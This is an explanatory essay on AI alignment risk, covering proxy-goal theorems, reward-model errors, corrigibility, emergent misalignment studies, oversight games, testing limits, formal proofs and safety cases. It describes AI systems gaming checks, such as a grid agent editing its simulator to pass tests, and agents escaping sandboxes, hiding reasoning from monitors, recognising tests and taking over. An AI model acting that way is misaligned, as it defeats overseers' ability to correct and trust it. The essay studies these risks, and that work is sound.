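One reply in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that conditions where mistakes are fatal differ from those where they are not, but argues that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a difference alone proves danger. But an American hairdryer made for 120 volts can burn out on Australia's 230, and engineers know to check the voltage because they understand hairdryers. With AI, the most worrying difference is that a strong system could really take over, and testers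 can only simulate that option.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that answers Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that even minor flaws might be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. It recommends that developers instead build systems that follow instructions in safe ways, and argues that these would tolerate much more error, especially at intermediate levels of capability. Several mathematical results are relevant to this disagreement because they show how the harm a flaw causes depends on how hard a machine pursues its goal.

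### When a goal leaves something out

A proxy is a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but captures only part of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which pursuing a proxy makes people worse off.

In one model, the world has a set of attributes that people value, and people's utility rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible, and each attribute has a minimum level. The designers give a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as possible. The omitted attributes use resources without adding to the proxy, so the machine takes resources away from them. If the world eventually settles into one state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

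Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the omitted two at 7 each.

| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
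|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does exactly what people want, and utility rises from 16 to 20. After that the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, until people are worse off than when they started. Somebody who watched only the first half would have thought the proxy worked.

The loss stops at 14.14 because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, needs two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set.) This holds, for example, if people value each further gain in an attribute less and each gain requires a larger sacrifice. Second, at least one omitted attribute must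 have a low enough minimum. For any level of utility, however terrible, there is then a minimum low enough that pursuing the proxy reduces people's utility to that level or below.

An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Suppose people's utility is x + y, the machine's proxy is x alone, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 64. Utility is highest, at 10, when both attributes are 5. The machine can push x towards 6, but only by driving y down. At x = 5.9 utility is about 8, at 5.999 it is 1.5, and at 5.9999 it is about −1.8. Each further 9 added to the decimal lowers utility by another 3.3 points and adds almost nothing to the proxy. A machine that stopped at 5.9 would have achieved 98 percent of the highest possible proxy score with utility only a fifth below its best, so nearly all the harm comes from pursuing the last 2 percent.

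In practice, many things that people value probably do have a lowest possible level, which limits how much can be lost when a machine's goals omit them. That limit is little comfort if the goals omit human survival, because the lowest level is then extinction.

### What removes the result

The theorem is about goals that omit attributes, and a goal that includes them all can be somewhat wrong with little loss of utility. If the website's machine pursued all four attributes but gave the first two 10 percent too much weight, utility would be 19.98 instead of 20.

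Wrong weights can still do a lot of harm when a goal rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple example in which an agent can move to a valuable final goal or stay at a stepping stone on the way. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it earns about 0.1 points a step. If the designers mistakenly give it 5 points for each step on the stepping stone, it earns 50 times as much by staying there and never reaches the goal. A person who valued money slightly for its own sake might likewise never spend any. The harm from an error in the weights therefore depends on whether the error makes a quite different behaviour score higher, as well as on the error's size.

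One of the two ways Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe to avoid the loss from omissions is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This is difficult because the machine would have to avoid side effects on things its designers never listed.

The second way is for people to keep changing the proxy. On the website, they could stop the machine once all four attributes reached 5, or tell it to work on something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can gain this way if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. With a wasteful machine, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. If the machine also leaves everything else alone, people who can change the proxy can eventually reach the best possible state.

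But all this assumes that people can still change the machine's goal or switch it off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the machine must not hinder them. An imperfect goal is therefore much less dangerous while people keep control, and the attempt to rely on good goals instead of control still requires control.

### Errors with heavy tails

A goal can also include everything that matters but measure it inaccurately. When companies train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually build a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new chatbots give the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024)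 asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty protects against mistakes in the reward model.

An answer's score is V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and otherwise it is light-tailed. Human height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall, but if their wealth adds up to ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

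With heavy-tailed error, a very high score is almost always a huge mistake by the reward model. Suppose the chatbot learns to exploit this by giving, once in every 100,000 answers, one that wrongly scores more than a million. This adds over ten points to its average score, while the other 99,999 answers stay the same. The KL penalty is tiny because the chatbot changes its behaviour so rarely and because, with a heavy tail, such answers were not very improbable before. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average score can rise without limit in this way while the penalty shrinks towards zero and the answers get no better.

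When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, selecting for higher scores keeps finding better answers. For example, if the true value V and the error X follow the same bell curve around zero, an answer that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average. If there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, the true value of the answers grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty.

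"Catastrophic" has a milder meaning here than for Yudkowsky and Soares. The chatbot ends up no better than before training, whereas the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can make people much worse off than they were. Developers can also remove the heavy tail by capping the score, though this may create a new flaw. For example, a share-trading program should pursue enormous gains, but a capped score would give it no reason to pursue any gain beyond the cap.

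The assumption that errors are independent of an answer's quality is harder to satisfy. Suppose that the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, light-tailed errors about mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the model happens to overrate, so selecting for high scores does little to improve quality.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two fairly small reward models. They ran both on random text and one on 16,000 answers written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous, and a search for text with extremely high scores found nothing that a chatbot could easily exploit. Yet other researchers had already found that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value, in which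 case light tails are not enough to make an imperfect score safe.

### How much a safe goal has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that a sufficiently capable machine would cause a catastrophe if given almost any fixed goal that scores outcomes rather than actions, such as "cure cancer". On their account, an incompetent machine is safe, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

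One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The company could add a rule against either trick once somebody had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

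The central theorem puts a minimum on the information about human preferences that a safe goal must contain:

information ≥ K / p.

K grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable machine could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. Any outcome that designers name in advance will probably turn out to be impossible, so they need roughly 1/p fallbacks. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

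That estimate looks too pessimistic. By the paper's own approximation, K depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one outcome in a billion is safe, picking one out takes about 30 bits. With a billion fallbacks, the minimum is a few gigabytes, and developers already train language models on far more text than that, although much of it is irrelevant to human values. Safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare for the minimum to reach billions of terabytes.

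The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum requirement may stay just as large, since every outcome in a group may be possible or impossible together. But some groups are nearly always possible, such as those in which the machine stops and leaves everything as it was. For such a group, p is close to 1 and the minimum requirement becomes small, though a machine that always stopped would be useless.

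Marklund and colleagues also prove that imperfect goals can be useful. Under a mild condition, designers who can convey only a little information can still do better than with no machine, provided they limit how hard it optimises. They call this "Goldilocks' law". Developers already apply such limits when they keep a model close to its original behaviour or stop training early. The law shows that a suitable goal and limit exist, but not how to find them or how large the benefit would be. It supports partial safety for machines of limited capability, but not for an unrestrained superintelligence with a fixed goal.

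### A flaw the machine helps to repair

All these models give the machine a goal that it doesn't want to change. Christiano instead proposes a corrigible system, which accepts correction and helps people carry it out. In an argument quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he says that an ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will probably persist or get worse. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself.

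If a system helps people correct it, small flaws in its goals would shrink, much as a ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Mathematicians call the bowl a "basin of attraction". Suppose a system's preferences are 10 percent wrong by some measure, and with its help people remove 30 percent of the remaining error in each new version. After ten versions the error is less than 0.3 percent. If each version instead made the error 30 percent larger, it would grow to nearly 14 times its original size. A small difference in how the system responds to correction would matter much more than the size of the original flaw.

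Some flaws would interfere with correction, though. A system with the wrong taste in music can help people fix that, but one that is slightly dishonest about its own flaws may not. In a discussion of corrigibility, a critic imagined an AI that could talk anybody into anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour. Christiano answered that he could ask such a system what it was trying to achieve. If it replied that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it that it had misunderstood its job. This works only if the system answers truthfully, so it has to be honest before people can begin to fix its other flaws.

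*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* distinguishes two kinds of work on corrigibility. Some researchers try to understand in theory what would make a system corrigible. Others expect designers to find and fix flaws as they appear, with the system's help, and the essay rejects this reliance on repeated fixing. One difficulty is that nobody can directly measure corrigibility, because it depends on the motive behind an action as well as the action itself. Developers who reward a system for seeming to accept correction may be training it only to appear corrigible.

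Christiano's argument nevertheless shows that flaws in a machine's initial goals need not lead to a bad outcome. Nobody has measured how wide the basin is, but if it is wide, developers only have to get a few properties approximately right, and the remaining flaws cause delays.

### A little concern for humans

If correction fails and a superintelligence takes over with mostly alien goals, it might still care about people slightly. A very powerful agent would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 20 times the energy humanity uses today, and all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

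Christiano made this argument in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty that everyone will die. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and thought a takeover would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

His main evidence is human behaviour. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to it. Humans are only one example, but they are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. He sees no reason why evolution should be unusually good at producing kindness. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and do things people like, which should if anything make kindness more likely. A mind with many messy preferences is also more likely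 to have at least a tiny share that are kind, because such a small concern uses too few of the mind's resources for selection to remove it.

Soares accepted part of this. He thought there was a decent chance that existing people would enjoy their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on what they want, in precisely the right way. But he doubted that it would. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive the results. It might satisfy a baby's preferences without letting the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in the required sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. And an AI could spend even a tiny budget for human preferences on something it liked slightly better.

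Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the other side hates the help. If people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures considered the help no better than murder, they would try something else. They could usually leave the creatures alone, which requires no deep theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection. This seems the better argument about ordinary kindness, but it assumes that the AI's concern resembles ordinary kindness.

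Other participants made the human example look less reassuring. One hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Another pointed out that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty, and thought death might be better than what such a machine would do. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing only the idea that it would care so little about them that it would kill them for their atoms.

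During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a badly aligned AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself, and he put the chance at no less than one in 1,000. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ...*, a later forum post, calls the debate "unresolved" and asks for a more explicit exchange. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares still say that AIs will not care about humans "in the way that matters".

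Even if Christiano is right that a machine with slight concern for humans would spare their lives, humanity would depend permanently on a machine it could not direct, correct or stop. That is an irreversible failure as this report defines it. But for someone who mainly fears extinction, a small amount of kindness could secure almost everything they care about.

### Narrow flaws that spread

Nobody can test how a superintelligence would treat people, but researchers can test whether a small fault in training stays small in current models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned,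 as were 6 percent of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

A control experiment suggests that the insecure code alone does not cause the wider misbehaviour. Most of that misbehaviour disappeared when the training material presented the same code as examples for a security course.

Other bad data can have a larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had extracted from the original model. Two versions of this treatment lowered the share to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. The model became more honest than it had been before the bad training,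 but about half of the misalignment remained.

There are two main explanations for the spread. The model may treat the bad data as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, and then imitate that author everywhere. Or the spread may be an accident of training, because some internal settings that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. The persona study tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Before the bad training, the researchers identified a set of internal patterns associated with the model's persona. When they removed these patterns from the model's activity throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the patterns to a model without the bad training, up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned. Removing the patterns only from the training updates barely changed the rate, which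 was 26.6 percent. These results favour the first explanation, at least for this model.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training could help predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, but that its cause is still in dispute. The effect is also hard to measure, because its rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

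These experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares by showing that developers cannot assume a flaw affects only the task in which it arose. But they also count against the pair's argument. If a model's good and bad traits depend partly on a shared persona, its behaviour across different areas is more connected than their warning about the many dimensions of alignment suggests, and training that strengthens a good persona might spread as well. The researchers also put the bad data in deliberately, and most of the answers were still acceptable. A chatbot that answers 6 percent of questions badly is a nuisance, but its developers can retrain it. A superintelligence with the same flaw would be far more dangerous if one of its bad answers was a decision to stop its developers from retraining it.

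## Whether near-certain safety could be reached and shown

Few people on either side ask for a risk of exactly zero. Amodei has written that people "can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building such systems itself. They agree that safeguards can improve the odds but differ on how small the risk from a superintelligence could get. Even a very small risk would reassure people only if somebody could show that it was small.

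### How safe is safe enough

Other industries state their safety standards in different units, so the figures are hard to compare. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak cites the airline record of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about one in 32 million flight hours.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives two American safety limits. Aircraft must have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors must have an annual chance of core damage below one in 10,000. Regulators set a much stricter limit for any single fault that could destroy an airliner, less than about once in a billion flight hours, because an airliner has many parts that could fail and their risks add up.

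During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly accepted a tiny risk that the first atomic bomb would end life on Earth.

| Standard or record | Figure | Unit | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline record | 1 in 16 million | per flight | Fatal accident |
| American limit for aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | per hour | Fatality |
| Target for a single airliner fault | 1 in a billion | per flight hour | Loss of the aircraft |
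| American limit for nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor per year | Damage to the core |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, or 1 in 3 million | once, for the first bomb | End of life on Earth |

The first four standards would be far too lax for irreversible failures. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, so one fatal accident per 16 million flights means two or three a year. If any such accident would end humanity, we would survive for about five months on average. A reactor that only just met the American limit would have a 1 percent chance of core damage in a century, but if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met it, the chance of core damage in at least one would be nearly 99 percent. People can accept that risk because core damage need not harm many people. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, little radiation escaped.

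If a superintelligence had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year. Keeping the risk over a century below one in a million would require a yearly risk below about one in 100 million.

AI companies have tended to state their risk limits in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with dangerous capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two people could agree on all the evidence about such a system and still disagree about whether a one-in-1,000 risk is low enough.

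### Compton's calculation

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing more energy and setting the whole atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the laboratory that built the bomb, took the question to Compton. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he went ahead because calculations had put the risk below a fixed limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives her figure for the limit as three in a million, while Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

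Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been such a probability. Teller and two colleagues had calculated that burning air, however hot, would lose energy faster than fusion could release it. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," Bethe said, as Nautilus reports. Before the first test, he worried only that the bomb might fizzle.

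Bethe's near-certainty came from a theory of the process and a wide margin of error. He had no record of successful trials to rely on, since nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb. But good physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, would take no part in the reaction. The lithium-7 did react, and the explosion was almost three times as powerful as they expected.

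Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he and three students think companies should have to calculate the probability of an advanced AI slipping out of human control, which they call the "Compton constant". News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian article, reports that Tegmark himself calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

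In the students' paper, Engels and colleagues examine a popular plan in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. To test how well this might work, they had language models play four games in which one model tries to evade another's supervision. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and the other looks for it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 91 percent of the time. When the evading model was rated 400 points higher in general capability, the supervisor succeeded in 51.7 percent of debates but only 9.4 to 13.5 percent of the other three games.

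Adding intermediate supervisors has limited benefit because every step has to succeed. Suppose supervision is easier than evasion, giving a supervisor a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. By the paper's formula, the supervisor then has an even chance against an opponent 400 points more capable. With one intermediate supervisor, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With two, the chance that all three steps succeed is 56 percent.

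To reduce the chance of failure to three in a million in a single step, a supervisor would need an advantage of about 2,200 points, roughly the gap between the world chess champion and a beginner. These games are a crude substitute for real control, because the models were only playing at escape and were far weaker than a superintelligence, and the supervisors had no other safeguards. The results cannot support an exact figure such as 90 percent, but they show that this kind of supervision is far from Compton's reported limit.

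### What testing can show

Developers have no theory of AI comparable to the physics Bethe used, so they rely heavily on tests. Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of failing in each trial. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about

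3/n.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single system about 340,000 years. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing alone could not establish the extreme reliability people want from aircraft software.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a good record is only weak evidence of future reliability. If all constant failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for t years without failing has a t/(t + T) chance of running for another T years without failing. After ten years without failure, its chance of lasting another century is only 9 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would take a record of 9,900 years. Other evidence, such as a good understanding of the design, can justify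 much more confidence, but that confidence comes mainly from the other evidence rather than from the record.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run a million copies of a system at once, so they could collect three billion hours of operation in about four months. But the tests must resemble the situations in which the system will be used, and a million copies given the same task provide little more information than one. Developers would also have to restart the count with each new version.

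The risk of irreversible failure is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe several such failures and calculate a rate. Nuclear engineers partly solve this problem by estimating the risk of core damage from more common events, such as pump failures and power cuts. AI developers could likewise count escapes from test environments, but they would still have to estimate what share of escapes would become irreversible. That share would probably rise as systems became more capable.

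The calculation also fails if a system can recognise tests. Suppose a hostile system recognises 99.99 percent of them and behaves well whenever it does. Out of a million tests, only about 100 reveal how it would behave in real use. If it passes all million, the testers may believe they have shown a failure rate below three in a million, but they can be confident only that the rate is below 3 percent. A superintelligence that recognised every test could pass any number of them without giving any evidence of its goals.

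### Proof in place of tests

A proof can cover every case, including cases no tester has thought of. The undecidability theorems do not prevent designers from building a particular system together with a proof. Two research programmes have tried to work out how to do this.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They suggest training a neural network on a task, then using AI tools to extract the method it has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. Another AI would search for a proof that the program meets requirements written by people. A small, simple checker would verify the proof, and special hardware would run only programs whose proofs had passed. People would not have to trust the AIs that wrote the program and the proof, because the checker would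 reject an invalid proof.

The extraction step may be the hardest. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak suspects that the methods inside AI systems are inherently messy, so that a description simple enough to understand would be accurate less than 99.999 percent of the time. If he is right, designers might have to build the program some other way, or accept one that performs worse than the network.

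David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An AI that controls an insulin pump can illustrate its three parts.

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the pump, it describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise.
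- The specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, the patient's blood sugar must stay above a dangerous level.
- The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

The proof can also establish a probability, for example that the patient's blood sugar will fall too low less than once in a million days.

Researchers had already proved useful properties of some small systems. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions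 of adjustable settings.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop his approach. AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which should reduce the work of producing them. But nobody has published such a proof about how a leading general-purpose AI will affect the world.

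### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about the insulin pump protects the patient only if the patient's body works as the model assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this problem with computer memory in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on their book's website. Somebody might correctly prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a particular memory cell. But in an attack called "rowhammer", a program changes the cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which causes an electrical disturbance that the diagram leaves out.

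Verified software has had similar trouble. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs. None was in the communication methods that the proofs covered, and most came from false assumptions about the surrounding software. A hostile superintelligence could look for weaknesses in anything the proofs did not cover.

The model that Dalrymple and colleagues need can be imperfect, because it can allow for a range of possibilities, and the proof holds as long as reality stays within that range. For example, a cautious model of computer memory could assume that a cell might change whenever a program rewrites neighbouring cells too often. The proof then covers known weaknesses and any unknown ones that happen to fall within the range. But a wider range makes fewer actions provably safe, and if the model allowed for everything, the system could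 not do anything.

Designers also have to write the specification. That is fairly easy for an insulin pump, but nobody knows how to define mathematically what would count as harm from a system that runs companies or governs countries. A narrower specification is easier to write. For example, people could ask a superintelligence for a computer-chip design and accept it only with a proof that the chip calculates correctly. But the proof would not rule out other effects, such as the chip leaking information by radio.

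A simple formula limits how much confidence a proof can give. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let q be the chance that an argument for safety has a flaw, s the risk if the argument is sound and f the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is

(1 − q)s + qf.

Suppose a proof puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model of the world is wrong in a way that matters. If the risk in that case is 10 percent, the total risk is about one in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so improving the proof to one in a trillion would barely change the total. To meet Compton's reported limit of three in a million, people would have to reduce the chance of a serious flaw in the model to about one in 33,000.

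If the risk without the proof would have been 10 percent, the proof in this example still makes catastrophe about 1,000 times less likely. That is a strong case for partial safety but a much weaker one for near-certainty, because nobody has a method for showing that a model of the whole world has only a one in 33,000 chance of a serious flaw.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a proof about a superintelligence's real behaviour is possible even in principle, and they do not ask for one. They "approve of society taking justified risks" but object that the present danger is extreme. They compare humanity to passengers in a car heading for a cliff, who don't need to discuss faulty seatbelts. On this view it hardly matters whether developers could ever reduce the risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million, because today's methods would leave catastrophe close to certain.

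Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes to a similar conclusion about today's methods in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that superintelligent agents of the kind companies are trying to build would take power from people instead of giving it to them, partly because the agents would think much faster than their supervisors and partly because competition would push companies to hand over more and more decisions. But he grants that very powerful AI might be controllable if people built it from systems with formally verified properties. His argument therefore leaves open whether other designs could be controlled, and it gives developers a reason to change course, even though progress would be slower and the systems would probably be less capable.

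### Safety cases

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so regulators in several industries ask for a safety case, a written argument that combines all the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough. It starts with a claim, such as "this reactor has less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of core damage". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones, about pumps or operators for example, and support each with evidence. Critics can then look for the weakest part. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that this format can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe, but note that researchers still have to settle how to write such cases.

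Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually including the parts the designers control. They then define the conditions in which people will use it, and usually consider only harm from its intended use. A safety case for a reactor might cover earthquakes up to a certain strength, and nobody would reject it for not covering a meteorite strike.

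OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped from restricted environments. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommends that developers prepare structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

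The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should penalise systems for exploiting flaws in their tests, keep records that agents cannot alter and track whether a system recognises that it is being tested. The programs that score a system should not see its written reasoning, because training might then teach it to hide bad intentions from the monitors that read this reasoning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. A run should also stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time.

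The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a system by OpenAI's staff or customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks they would be a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. The blogger's main objection is that they do not treat failed or abandoned attempts at misbehaviour as incidents. This omission also matters for the statistics, because failed attempts are among the few warnings people can count before an irreversible failure.

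By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company requires one safety review before a system moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

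OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not lead them to do so.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

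If a model could plan an attempt without revealing its reasoning, its clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence of safety. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo's review is a useful check on OpenAI's conclusions, but a six-person team working for four months cannot collect enough evidence to show that the risk is as low as a few in a million.

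### What a case could claim for a superintelligence

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that developers might use to justify releasing advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it would not cause one even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

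The argument from inability works well for weak systems, but it can hardly be made for a superintelligence unless people severely restrict its access to the world. The claim then depends on those restrictions.

An argument from safeguards has to assume that the system might be hostile. In 2024, Anthropic sketched possible arguments of this kind for a hypothetical model that might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities. Tomek Korbak and colleagues later described what a complete case based on such safeguards could look like, but nobody has demonstrated such a case, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The developers of a superintelligence would also have to show that safeguards tested against weaker systems would still work against it.

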